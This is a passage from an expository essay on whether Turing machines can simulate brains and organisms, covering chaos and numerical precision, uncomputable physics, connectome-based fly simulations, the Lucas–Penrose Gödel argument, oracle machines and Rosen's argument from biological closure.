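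Gandy's theorem is hard to apply to brains mainly because he excluded analog systems, whose quantities vary continuously. The computer pioneer Konrad Zuse and the computer scientist Edward Fredkin proposed that the universe is discrete at a scale too small to observe. If they were right, a theorem like Gandy's might cover brains. But Piccinini notes that there is no direct evidence for their proposal, and most physical theories treat space, time and many other quantities as continuous.

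### Exact voltages and approximate ones

If a neuron's voltage can be any real number within some range, a Turing machine almost certainly cannot represent it exactly. There are more real numbers than programs, so most real numbers have digits that no program can generate. A Turing machine also cannot exactly reproduce the voltage's change from one such number to another.

This rules out an exact simulation, but it does so for a rolling stone as much as for a brain. The interesting question is whether small errors stay small. Consider a neuron whose voltage is returning to its resting level V₀ from a starting level V₁. In the simplest model, its voltage after time t is

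V(t) = V₀ + (V₁ − V₀)e^(−t/τ)

where the constant τ sets how quickly the voltage returns. With a resting level of −70 millivolts, a start at −60 and τ of 20 milliseconds, the voltage after 20 milliseconds is about −66.3. If the simulation's starting value is wrong by 0.01 millivolts, the error shrinks to less than 0.0001 within 100 milliseconds. A Turing machine can calculate the formula to as many digits as anyone wants.

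More realistic models, such as the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, cannot be solved with a simple formula, so programs solve them in small time steps. Because the rates of change in these equations vary smoothly, a program can calculate in advance how small the steps must be to keep the final error below a chosen limit. A Turing machine can therefore approximate the solutions to any accuracy. This is strong evidence that the processes these equations describe are computable, though a neuron also contains processes that the equations leave out.

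Thresholds cause one difficulty. A model neuron might fire if and only if its voltage reaches −55 millivolts. If the voltage peaks at exactly −55, a program that calculates the peak with increasing precision may never determine whether it falls just short. This problem probably comes from the model's perfectly sharp threshold. In a real neuron, ion channels open progressively and at random, so a voltage very near the threshold only makes a spike more or less likely.

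### Random events

Random events seem to give physical systems a power that Turing machines lack. Suppose a detector beside a radioactive sample writes 1 for each second in which an atom decays and 0 for each second in which none does, forever. If the decays are truly random, then with probability 1 no Turing machine could print the resulting string, because there are far more infinite strings than programs. Piccinini replies that although the sample does something a Turing machine cannot, it does not compute more, because nobody can give it a problem and rely on its answer.

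It is more reasonable to require a simulation of a brain to give each possible course of events the right probability than to require it to match random events one by one. Exact matching is too strict a standard, since even a second brain in exactly the same starting state would fail it. Under that standard, randomness would refute the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis. A brain produces only a finite record in its lifetime, and for any finite string there is a Turing machine that prints it, but no program could predict which random events will occur.

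A Turing machine can simulate random events in a brain if it can approximate the probability of each one. Suppose a synapse releases transmitter in response to 30% of spikes, independently each time. The chance that it responds to only the first and last of four spikes is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 4.4%, and a machine can calculate the chances of all 16 patterns in the same way. To generate one typical pattern, it also needs random digits or good pseudorandom ones.

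The probabilities need not be exact either. If the probability of each event is wrong by at most one in a million, the probability of any outcome of a thousand such events is wrong by at most one in a thousand.

### Chaos and the doubling map

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered this in 1961, when he restarted a weather simulation with rounded numbers from a printout and got completely different weather. If the brain's activity is chaotic, any rounding error in a simulation could grow until it changed the result.

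The doubling map is one of the simplest chaotic systems. It starts with a number from 0 up to but not including 1, doubles it, and drops the whole-number part if the result is 1 or more:

x → 2x mod 1

In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and the digit that crosses the point disappears. The number 0.1011, which is 0.6875 in decimal, loses one digit at each step.

| Step | Binary | Decimal |
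|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1011 | 0.6875 |
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Repeatedly doubling a number and keeping only the fractional part takes any number with 53 binary digits after the point to zero within 53 steps, and it then stays there. The exact map takes 1/3 to 2/3 and back forever, because the binary expansion of 1/3 never ends. A computer that rounds 1/3 to 53 binary digits makes an error of less than 10^−16, and although doubling introduces no further rounding error, the computed value still reaches zero at step 53. The computer's long-run average is therefore 0, while the true average is 1/2 for almost every starting number.

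*When Chaos Meets Computers* warned about this failure in 2004. In *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2019), Boghosian, Coveney and Wang showed that it also occurs with multipliers other than 2. They used single-precision numbers, a common 32-bit format. Only about a billion of these lie between 0 and 1, so they could work out where every one ends up. They then compared the resulting long-run averages of x, x² and so on up to x^100 with the exact ones.

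| Multiplier | Long-run result in single precision |
|---|---|
| Even whole numbers | Every run ends at 0 |
| Odd whole numbers | Small errors, though about 100 times those from rounding alone |
| 5/4 | Errors of up to about 2.5% |
| 4/3 | Errors of up to about 14% |
| 3/2 | Errors of up to about 7.5% |

The errors for fractional multipliers are more worrying than the collapse to zero, because nobody would notice them without knowing the right answer. They arise because the computed numbers fall into a few repeating cycles. For a multiplier of 3/2, the exact map has infinitely many cycles, but the computed map has only ten, the longest of which repeats after 11,050 steps.

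Programmers often defend such simulations with the shadowing lemma. According to this theorem, in certain chaotic systems, a computed path with small errors stays close to some true path. Boghosian and colleagues point out that this true path may be atypical. For instance, the doubling map stays at zero forever if it starts there, but almost no other starting number behaves like that.

They also argue that more digits would not fix the problem. The Science Museum's *The problem with digital computers* reports Coveney's general conclusion that "Computers can't simulate everything". *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully* (Highfield, 2026) applies the result to the brain. Highfield argues that brains are full of feedback and chaotic processes, so we should not assume that a digital computer can do everything an analog brain does, or that simulating the brain's activity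 would produce consciousness.

### More digits, and what remains of the objection

A Turing machine can change the number of digits it keeps during a calculation. To compute T steps of the doubling map and get an answer accurate to k binary places, it needs T + k binary digits at the start. For 1,000 steps and ten places, 1,010 digits are enough. It can also store 1/3 as a pair of whole numbers, 1 and 3, and follow the endless cycle without rounding.

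Boghosian and colleagues are right that a simulation using any fixed number of digits fails if it runs long enough. But enough digits give the right answer for a run of any given length, and the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis requires only this, because its program is allowed to use more memory for a longer simulation.

The failure they found is therefore another difference between a finite automaton and a Turing machine. A simulation with fixed precision has finitely many states, so it must eventually repeat itself. *Numerical methods for Chaotic ODE* (2025) illustrates this with an 8-bit format that has only 49 numbers from 0 to 1. Every path a chaotic map takes through those numbers soon enters a cycle.

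Noise can even make a chaotic system easier to simulate. Suppose a program stores 53 random binary digits and, at each doubling, fills the empty last place with a new random digit. The new digits keep the number from dying away to zero, and its leading digits behave exactly like those of the true doubling map from a random starting point. The program therefore gets the statistics right indefinitely, although it does not follow any one true path. Brains are noisy too, so a simulation of one may need only the right statistics. However, adding noise will not fix every simulation this well.

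In *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision*, Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026) recommend reducing the errors by averaging over many short runs instead of relying on a few long ones. They tested four chaotic maps with up to 24 binary digits of precision. For one of them, the logistic map x → 4x(1 − x), the error in the distribution of values fell to about 0.0005 after 95 steps, then eventually rose about 200-fold to about 0.097.

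Ah-Weng and Coveney also found that an extra digit of precision sometimes makes the long-run error worse. With 23 digits, the logistic map's final error was only 0.016. A small increase in precision therefore may not improve the statistics of a simulated chaotic brain circuit. Ah-Weng and Coveney add that low-precision weather and climate models have nevertheless worked well, perhaps because systems with many variables have vastly more states and take longer to repeat.

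Chaos is a much stronger objection to predicting a particular brain. Suppose that small differences in a brain's activity double every 10 milliseconds. They would grow by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30, in one second. To predict a voltage to within a millivolt one second ahead, we would have to measure the starting state to within about 10^−30 millivolts, which no instrument could do. Random events would also make the prediction wrong long before the second was over.

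Highfield's conclusion about consciousness would follow only if a conscious brain had to keep to one exact path. A living brain does not, because thermal noise constantly pushes it onto slightly different paths. A simulation that took another path the same brain could have taken would be faithful in every way that seems likely to matter for behaviour, though that would not settle whether the simulation was conscious.

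### Uncomputable physics

Real numbers, randomness and chaos do not rule out approximate simulation. A more serious obstacle would be a process that starts from computable conditions and produces a result that no Turing machine can even approximate. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that the ordinary wave equation in three dimensions, which describes how sound spreads, has such solutions.

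A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a wave starts at rest, with height f(r) at distance r from a central point, and travels one unit of distance per unit of time. According to the wave equation, the height at the centre at time t is f(t) + t·f′(t), where f′ is the slope of the starting shape. As the wave converges on the centre, it turns steepness into height. We can now choose a shape whose heights are computable but whose slope is not:

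f(r) = Σ 2^(−a(n)−n) sin(2^n(r − 1))

Here a(n) is the index of the nth machine to halt when a program runs all possible Turing machines side by side. The sum has infinitely many ripples, and the nth is at most 2^−n high. A machine can therefore compute f(r) to any accuracy by adding up enough of the early ripples. But at distance 1, the nth ripple has a slope of 2^−a(n), so the total slope is a binary number whose digits encode which machines halt. All the ripples have zero height at distance 1, so the height at the centre at time 1 equals this number. A Turing machine that could approximate it to any accuracy would solve the halting problem.

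According to Copeland's entry, it is an open question whether such starting conditions are physically possible. There are good reasons to doubt that neurons have them. If the unit of distance were a centimetre, the thirtieth ripple would have a wavelength smaller than an atom. A medium made of atoms could carry only finitely many of the ripples, and a Turing machine can compute a finite sum. Also, when voltage spreads passively along a nerve fibre, it behaves more like heat than sound. Its ripples fade, the finest ones fastest, so they never build up into a peak that depends on infinitely fine detail.

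The other well-known example concerns the spectral gap, which is the difference in energy between a quantum system's lowest state and the next one up. Some materials have no gap because their possible energies are continuous. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can determine, for every system in a certain family, whether it has a gap. They encoded the halting problem in the interactions between the particles.

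The proof applies to idealised materials of unlimited size, whereas a brain has a finite number of particles. Cubitt has acknowledged that the models are somewhat artificial and may not extend to more natural ones. A system can also be easy to simulate even if some questions about it have no computable answer. For example, a Turing machine can simulate any other for any number of steps, but it cannot always determine whether the other will halt.

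Nobody has shown that neurons use either of these effects. The physicist Roger Penrose has proposed a different uncomputable process in the brain, but it depends on physics that is still hypothetical. On present evidence, a Turing machine could probably simulate a brain to any useful accuracy, though nobody has proved the general thesis that would guarantee this.

### Computable in principle and feasible in practice

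A process can be computable but too slow to simulate in practice. A human brain contains roughly 5 × 10^25 molecules, if we treat it as water. A program that followed them all for one second, in the steps of 10^-15 seconds typical of molecular simulations, would have to make about 5 × 10^40 updates. A supercomputer making 10^18 updates per second would need more than a quadrillion years.

The same supercomputer could update each of 10^15 synapses a thousand times in one second, if moving the data took no extra time. Whether simulating a human brain is feasible therefore depends mostly on how much detail the simulation needs. Computing speed may not be the main obstacle if a few numbers per synapse are enough, but no foreseeable computer will be fast enough if the exact arrangement of molecules matters.

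Quantum effects could make the task even harder. A full description of 300 particles, each with two basic states, can require 2^300 numbers, which is more than there are elementary particles in the observable universe. A quantum computer might simulate some such systems efficiently. It can compute only the functions that a Turing machine can, but it may be so much faster that it refutes the extended Church–Turing thesis, the claim that Turing machines are roughly as efficient as any other device. If a brain relied on large-scale quantum computation, a Turing machine might therefore be able to simulate it in principle but not in practice.

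### Simulated flies and mice

Researchers have made the most progress with the fruit fly because they have a complete map of its neurons and their connections, called a connectome. The map of an adult female's brain, published in 2024, covers 139,255 neurons. In September 2026, researchers released a map of an adult male's central nervous system, which has about 166,700 neurons and includes the nerve cord, which carries signals between the brain and the body.

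A connectome shows how many synapses connect each pair of neurons, but a simulation also needs to know how strong and how fast those synapses are, and how each neuron responds to its inputs. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that modellers usually treat each neuron as a leaky threshold unit, like the one in the previous section. They then take the remaining numbers from earlier studies, guess them, or adjust them until the model behaves well.

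In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues tested an extremely simple version. They gave every neuron the same properties and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by one constant for the whole brain. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. So the wiring map alone must contain much of the information needed to predict this response. Mineault notes that brains are very similar from fly to fly, and that wiring determines more of their function than it does in the mammalian cortex, where learning matters more.

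In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected a model of this type, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, to a simulated body. The virtual fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports a behavioural accuracy of 91%, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing which behaviours the company compared. A virtual fly can also walk convincingly even if many of its neurons have the wrong activity. The model's synapses never change, so it cannot form memories.

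Other researchers have applied a stricter test by comparing simulated activity with recordings from living flies. 许 (2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, reports on two models tested this way by a team at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia. In 2024 the team and colleagues in Tübingen built a network from the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect moving objects in videos. The activity it predicted for individual neurons agreed with recordings from flies that were watching movement.

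The Janelia team's newer model, presented in November 2026, includes a body with thousands of bristles and other sensors, and its 96 leg muscles are connected to the matching motor neurons. When the researchers prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, the neurons that carry steering signals down from the brain showed patterns similar to those in living flies. Activating these neurons while the virtual fly walked forward made it turn. This is better evidence than realistic movement alone, because it tests what the neurons contribute.

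Training can also hide a model's faults. After the release of the male connectome, hobbyists posted videos in which virtual flies appeared to play video games. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations with available code did not run a complete loop from the senses through the brain to movement. In some, the programmers had added a flexible trained controller that could do the task regardless of the fly's wiring. A simple way to check is to shuffle the connections and see whether the virtual fly still plays as well.

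A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and nobody has yet mapped all their connections. In 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions simulated a whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Because they had no complete map, they generated the connections from data about neuron types and the links between regions. The project showed that a supercomputer can run a model of this size, but it did not test whether the model could predict what a particular mouse would do.

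## Arguments that minds or organisms do what no Turing machine can

Evidence from physics suggests, but does not prove, that a Turing machine could approximate a brain to any useful accuracy. Some philosophers and biologists argue that minds or organisms can, or at least might, do things that no Turing machine can. Their arguments start from mathematical logic, the theory of computation, and the way living things maintain themselves.

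### The Gödel argument

In 1931 Gödel showed that no consistent formal system can prove all the truths of arithmetic. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference that a machine could apply, and it is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. For any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel constructed a sentence G that is true if and only if F does not prove it. If F proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists, and therefore that G is false. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G, and G is true. Adding G to the axioms creates a larger system with a new unprovable sentence.

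The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that minds are therefore not machines. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. If a mathematician is equivalent to a Turing machine, some formal system F proves exactly the arithmetical sentences that the mathematician can prove.
2. F is consistent, so it cannot prove its sentence G.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. F therefore leaves out something the mathematician can prove. The same reasoning applies to every F, so the mathematician is not equivalent to any Turing machine.

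Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). One of his versions uses halting instead of formal systems. Suppose that mathematicians use a procedure A that stops only when it has established that a given machine will run forever on a given input. We can build a machine D that takes any machine's rule table, applies A to that machine running on its own rule table, and halts if A stops. If D halted when given its own rule table, A would have wrongly certified that D runs forever on that input. So if A never makes mistakes, D runs forever and A can never establish this, although we seem to have just established it ourselves.

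The main reply is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To know G itself, which F cannot prove, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960. Mathematicians have good reasons to trust the usual axioms of arithmetic, but the F in Lucas's argument would have to cover everything the mathematician could ever prove, and nobody has shown that such a system is consistent. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. A mathematician equivalent to F would therefore be unable to prove that F is consistent, and we seem to be in that position.

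Being confident in one's axioms does not guarantee that they are consistent. The logician Gottlob Frege published a system that he thought rested on sound logical principles, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him showing that those principles led to a contradiction.

The mathematician would also have to know which system F is. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf observed in 1967 that a person might be a Turing machine without being able to find out which one. Gödel thought his theorems supported only the conclusion that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are arithmetical problems that no human mind could ever solve. He believed the first but did not claim to have proved it.

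Turing questioned the assumption of consistency, saying in a 1947 lecture that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". Gödel's theorem limits machines that never assert anything false, but a machine that sometimes guesses could assert G and withdraw the claim if it caused problems. Lucas replied that human contradictions are slips, like a machine's malfunctions. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a person who really was an inconsistent system would have to accept every statement. But a program need not draw every possible conclusion. It can drop an assumption when it finds a contradiction, as mathematicians did with Frege's axioms.

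Lokhorst (2000), in *Why I Am Not a Super Turing Machine*, gives a different reply, which he takes from Minsky. A finite machine, such as a lookup table, could in principle match Lucas's behaviour for his whole life, including everything he wrote about Gödel. Lucas could answer that he meant what a mathematician could prove with unlimited time. But we have even less reason to assume that a mathematician who works forever would remain consistent.

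Penrose's conclusion is more careful than Lucas's. He argues that mathematicians do not find truths by using an algorithm they could know to be sound, meaning that it never yields a falsehood. They might still use one that occasionally fails, or one whose soundness they cannot establish. Penrose considers both possibilities implausible, partly because such an algorithm for advanced mathematics would not have helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. But natural selection could have favored general abilities for language and reasoning that people later applied to mathematics.

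Mathematical proofs that AI systems find bear on how much insight to expect from machines, not on this logical argument.

### Penrose's quantum proposal

Penrose inferred that the brain must use a physical process that no Turing machine can simulate, and he looked for it in a future theory of quantum gravity. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several states. Penrose proposed that gravity makes superpositions collapse into a single state, and that the outcome might be uncomputable rather than merely random. In the 1990s he and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this collapse happens in microtubules, protein tubes that help give cells their shape.

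A common objection is that warm surroundings destroy superpositions very quickly, a process called decoherence. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that superpositions in the brain would last at most about 10^-13 seconds, a ten-billionth of the duration of a spike. Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 with estimates of 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds for microtubules. Even if they are right, longer-lasting superpositions would not be enough to take the brain beyond a Turing machine, because a quantum computer that obeys present-day physics computes only what a Turing machine can. The brain would also need Penrose's uncomputable kind of collapse, for which there is no experimental evidence.

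### Oracle machines

In *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*, Copeland argues that a brain could do what no Turing machine can and still be a machine. He relies on the oracle machine from Turing's 1938 doctoral thesis, a Turing machine with an extra basic operation that gives the values of some function no Turing machine can compute. To use this operation, the machine marks off a string on its tape and enters a special state. A component called the oracle then puts it into one of two other states, which stand for the answers 1 and 0, and the machine resumes following its ordinary rules.

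Suppose the oracle gives the values of the halting function. To find out whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, the machine could write out the rule table of a second machine that searches for an exception and halts if it finds one. The first machine would then query the oracle to find out whether the second halts.

1. An oracle machine follows a finite program step by step, so it is a computing machine.
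2. Some oracle machines compute functions that no Turing machine can.
3. Nothing we know rules out a process in the brain that does the work of an oracle.
4. The brain might therefore be a computing machine that no Turing machine can simulate.

Copeland adds two hypotheses to three that the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird had already distinguished.

| Is the brain a computing machine? | What could simulate its cognitive activity? | Who proposed the option |
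|---|---|---|
| Yes | A Turing machine | Johnson-Laird |
| No | A Turing machine | Johnson-Laird |
| No | No computing machine, at least not completely | Johnson-Laird |
| Yes | An oracle machine but no Turing machine | Copeland |
| No | An oracle machine but no Turing machine | Copeland |

Copeland needs only a physical process that does what an oracle does, whether or not we call the whole device a machine. Turing wrote that an oracle "cannot be a machine", and he used oracles to compare the difficulty of mathematical problems, without considering how anyone might build one. The definition of an oracle machine shows that the idea of such a process is coherent, and that "computational" need not mean "Turing-computable". *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) remarks that if minds were hypercomputational, meaning that they computed something no Turing machine can, we would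 need non-computational theories of them. On Copeland's broader use of "computational", a theory that described the mind as an oracle machine would still be computational.

The claim that nothing rules out an oracle in the brain is the argument's weak point, because it gives no reason to expect one. Copeland's example of a possible oracle is a stored electric charge whose exact size, written out in digits, lists the values of the halting function. Like a neural network with an uncomputable weight, it can only look up answers already stored in it. Copeland presents such devices only to illustrate what is possible in principle.

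Chalmers argues that noise makes such devices irrelevant in practice. If background noise hides everything below one part in 10^10, a Turing machine that calculates to one part in 10^20 does as well as the system itself. Copeland replies that noise might have no fixed minimum. Each level of precision might then require a different Turing machine, and there might be no general method for finding the next one. This is logically possible, but a brain at body temperature always has thermal noise, so one sufficiently precise simulation would probably be enough.

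Oracle machines also create a problem for Penrose. No machine with a halting oracle can compute the halting function for machines of its own kind. A stronger oracle could, but machines with that oracle could not compute their own halting function, and so on without end. Penrose's argument applies at every level, so if it is sound, mathematicians do not use any knowably sound procedure that an oracle machine could carry out, however powerful the oracle. Penrose recognised this and called the result alarming. He suggested that human understanding might differ from every oracle machine without being stronger than all of them.

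Copeland tries to make sense of this suggestion by appealing to problems that no Turing machine can solve but that are easier than the halting problem. Mathematicians have proved that such problems exist, and perhaps the physics of the mind is that hard to compute. But Penrose's argument also applies to a machine with an oracle for exactly those problems, so it is unclear what sound procedure mathematicians could be using. An argument that rules out every definite procedure probably depends on something other than the limits of Turing machines. The flaw is most likely the assumption that we can know our own soundness.

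### What finite observations could show

Suppose someone claimed to be able to tell whether any given Turing machine halts. We could confirm an answer of "yes" by running the machine until it stopped. To confirm an answer of "no", we would need a proof, and a Turing machine that searched through every proof in the same formal system would eventually find that proof too.

A long run of correct answers to the halting question would not show that a mind or organism does what no Turing machine can either, because some lookup table would match any finite run of answers. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that a two-symbol Turing machine with five working states, started on a blank tape, either halts within 47,176,870 steps or never halts. Anyone who remembers that number and has a computer can therefore answer the halting question correctly for trillions of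 machines.

Lokhorst generalises the point by arguing that we can make only finitely many observations of a brain, each with limited precision, so some finite automaton would produce the same results. This holds even for a neural network with uncomputable weights that proceeds in discrete steps. Its neurons take only finitely many values during any finite period, and a network restricted to those values would behave identically during that period. He concludes that we have no reason to regard people as more than finite automata.

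However, a theory can be preferable to others that fit the same observations. Lokhorst mentions that epicycles, circles that move on other circles, can approximate planetary orbits, but that ellipses are simpler and easier to work with. Copeland similarly argues that a table could always match a machine with limited resources, but that the best explanation of the machine might still be that it would compute an uncomputable function with unlimited resources.

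An explanation of the brain that relies on an uncomputable process would need a well-tested physical theory that predicts the process, evidence that neurons use it, and some account of how its results survive noise. Lokhorst is right that nobody has yet provided good theoretical reasons to describe the brain this way.

Lokhorst also argues that such an ability could not belong only to humans. The human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits, so it cannot contain an infinite table or an uncomputable number. The ability would have to come from physics or chemistry, and he doubts that only the brain could have access to it. He is right about the genome, but his conclusion is too strong. Electricity is everywhere in nature, yet only a few animals have organs that stun prey with it. A finite genome could likewise build an organ that used a widespread process.

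In *We should only look for the Computational Mind*, Petters and Jung (2024) argue that the Church–Turing thesis does not cover the kinds of computation that matter most for minds. They claim that a machine that takes one finite input and returns one finite output is a poor model of minds, which interact with the world, do several things at once and must respond in time. For example, someone who turns to look at a noise changes what they will see next, and a model that receives a fixed list of images leaves out this loop. Petters and Jung expressly reject reading their argument as a defence of hypercomputation, and they accept that no programming language computes more functions than a Turing machine.

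This is a good reason to choose richer models of the mind, but a Turing machine can still simulate such an exchange if it also simulates the surroundings or receives new inputs as they arrive. It can track time by recording when each event happens, although it may run too slowly to control a body. Petters and Jung's argument therefore concerns how best to describe the mind's workings, not which functions the mind can compute.

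### Rosen's argument from life

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen looked for the limits of computation in organisms. A living cell makes its own enzymes, the proteins that speed up its chemical reactions, whereas most factories buy their machines. Rosen described this difference using Aristotle's terms. A product's material cause is what it comes from, such as the nutrients a cell takes in, and its efficient cause is whatever carries out the change, such as an enzyme. A system is closed to efficient causation if it produces all its own efficient causes, although it still takes in matter and energy from outside.

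Rosen represented this with three equations:

B = f(A), f = Φ(B), Φ = B(f)

In Rosen's model of an organism, metabolism, f, turns nutrients A into products B, and a repair process, Φ, uses B to renew f. Something must also renew Φ, and something else must renew that, apparently without end. Rosen ended the regress by letting B renew Φ. In *Life Itself* (1991) he used this closure to argue that organisms are not computable.

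1. Every organism is closed to efficient causation.
2. If a Turing machine can simulate a system, the system divides into separate parts with separate states.
3. A closed loop of efficient causes cannot divide in this way, because each part would need another part to produce it, without end.
4. No Turing machine can therefore simulate an organism.

In *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life*, Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010) say it is uncontroversial that organisms must make their own catalysts. The dispute is about whether this makes organisms impossible to simulate.

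Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, answered Rosen by solving his equations in the lambda calculus, where the same expression can be a function, an input or a result. If we write fA for "f applied to A", the first equation gives B = fA. Substituting this into the third gives Φ = (fA)f, and substituting both into the second gives

f = ((fA)f)(fA)

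This defines f in terms of itself, which is common in programming. A standard expression called the fixed-point operator solves any equation of this form. The result is a program f that writes B, which writes Φ, which writes f.

Evaluating this f requires evaluating f again first, so the calculation never finishes. Rosen would not have accepted it as a simulation, because he required a simulation to halt with an answer for every input in its domain. But ordinary computability theory also covers programs that run forever, as Turing's original machines did. Mossio and colleagues therefore showed that a finite program can have Rosen's circular structure, but they did not show that the program behaves like a cell.

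Rosen's defenders often say that the loop is uncomputable because it is impredicative. An impredicative definition defines something by referring to a collection that includes it. Mossio and colleagues reply that Rosen's equations are circular without being impredicative. They add that impredicative definitions can be computable, and that computer scientists have used a formal system full of them to design programming languages.

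Other researchers have built working simulations. Piedrafita and colleagues (2010), in *A Simple Self-Maintaining Metabolic System*, studied a small chemical network in which a catalyst helps make the material for its own replacement. Gatherer and Galpin (2013), in *Rosen's (M,R) system in process algebra*, simulated Rosen's three reactions directly, treating f, B and Φ each as a single kind of molecule and keeping 1,000 molecules of nutrient available. With one set of reaction rates, the system settled at about 495 free molecules of B, 286 of f and 577 of Φ. With another set, a calculation of average behaviour predicted a stable system, but in a run that included chance events, all reactions stopped partway through.

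Gatherer and Galpin do not claim to have proved Rosen wrong. They report Cárdenas and colleagues' objection that the lambda-calculus version treats all of a cell's products as catalysts, when only some are. Gatherer and Galpin's own simulation makes a similar simplification. Rosen's followers also distinguish a simulation, which need only imitate behaviour, from a model, whose causes must correspond to those of the organism. In a Turing machine, the only efficient cause is the head, and no Turing machine makes its own head. Mossio and colleagues agree that life is not computable in this sense.

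But then the argument shows only that a computer simulating a cell does not build itself as a cell does, not that a Turing machine cannot simulate an organism. Rosen's objection to von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton has the same limit. According to *Genealogies of organizational closure*, Rosen thought that the automaton rested on a confusion between a universal computer and a universal constructor. A program can calculate how to build a copy without building one, and it may still predict what the copy will do.

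Korbak (2023) raises a further objection in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, which is that Rosen's argument treats living systems as unchanging in time and independent of their materials. In a real cell, existing enzymes help make new ones, which later replace them. If f at one moment produces the f of the next, there is no loop at any single moment, and a program can calculate the sequence step by step.

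López-Díaz, Sayama and Gershenson (2024), in *The Origin and Evolution of Information Handling*, add time to a later version of Rosen's theory and claim to demonstrate that life is hypercomputational. Yet they also say that simulating their system amounts to calculating a joint probability distribution, for which they recommend a standard sampling method. They then represent the system as a set of communicating automata. The automaton they write out has a memory that counts up to a fixed limit, so a Turing machine could simulate it. A Turing machine could also simulate several such automata exchanging messages if the rules for the messages were computable.

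*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) restates the theory in a form that is easier to test. It argues that the parts of a living system act, decay and regenerate at different speeds, and that closure exists only as this process unfolds. The paper calls its position "computationally enactivist"; enactivism is the view that cognition arises from a living body's activity in its surroundings. Researchers can look for closure by disrupting a component and observing whether the system rebuilds it. Such a test could show whether something maintains itself as an organism does, but a positive result would not show that the process was uncomputable.

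Bishop and Nasuto (2026) also give metabolism a central place in *From Maps to Metabolism*. They argue that consciousness depends on the physical organisation of living or similar systems rather than on abstract computation, a view they call non-computational physicalism. This view does not imply that brains produce behaviour that no Turing machine could reproduce, because they object that even a perfect simulation would leave something out.

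### Relevance realisation

In *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues extend Rosen's argument from the chemistry of organisms to their behaviour. They distinguish small worlds such as chess, in which every problem and option has an exact definition, from the large world in which organisms live. In the large world, cues are scarce and ambiguous, and any of countless features might matter. Before an organism can solve a problem, it has to pick out the features that matter for its goals. Jaeger and colleagues call this relevance realisation and argue that it is not algorithmic.

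1. An algorithm works only within a small world that someone has defined for it.
2. Nobody can specify in advance all the features of the large world that might become relevant. These features have no property in common, and choosing which ones to consider is a further problem of relevance, which leads to a regress.
3. Organisms nevertheless manage to pick out what is relevant.
4. The way they do so is therefore not an algorithm, and no algorithm can capture it completely.

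The argument wrongly infers "not computable" from "not specified in advance". An algorithm needs rules fixed in advance, but not a list of the things they will apply to. A short program can test whether any given number is prime, even though nobody can list all the primes. The eight-rule adder from the first section can add numbers that nobody has ever written down, and a universal Turing machine can run programs that its designer never imagined. To show that relevance is uncomputable, Jaeger and colleagues would have to prove that no fixed set of rules, however general, could identify what is relevant.

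Jaeger and colleagues could reply that relevant features, unlike prime numbers, have no shared definition. But a program can learn from feedback which features help it reach a goal, without any general definition of relevance. Its designer still has to decide what signals it receives, just as evolution has determined which signals an animal's senses can detect. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of a bacterium that swims towards nutrients by changing how its flagella move. They attribute this behaviour to trial and error over countless generations, and a program could follow the same simple rule.

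The regress does not separate organisms from algorithms either. If every choice of what to consider required an earlier choice, no organism could ever act. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that inherited habits and the goal of staying alive give organisms a starting point, but a program can also have built-in starting points. They object that a program's goals come from outside, whereas an organism's arise from its need to stay alive. This may be an important difference between organisms and present-day computers, but a difference in where goals come from does not imply that no Turing machine could compute an organism's behaviour.

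Jaeger and colleagues compare their argument to Gödel's and ask why the world should be completely formalisable if mathematics is not. Gödel defined a formal system exactly and constructed a sentence that the system could not prove. Jaeger and colleagues have no comparable definition of relevance and no proof that every algorithm must miss some particular case. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024) presents a mathematical model as a formalisation of relevance realisation. If the model succeeds, it is a direct counterexample to their argument, though they could say that it captures only part of the process.

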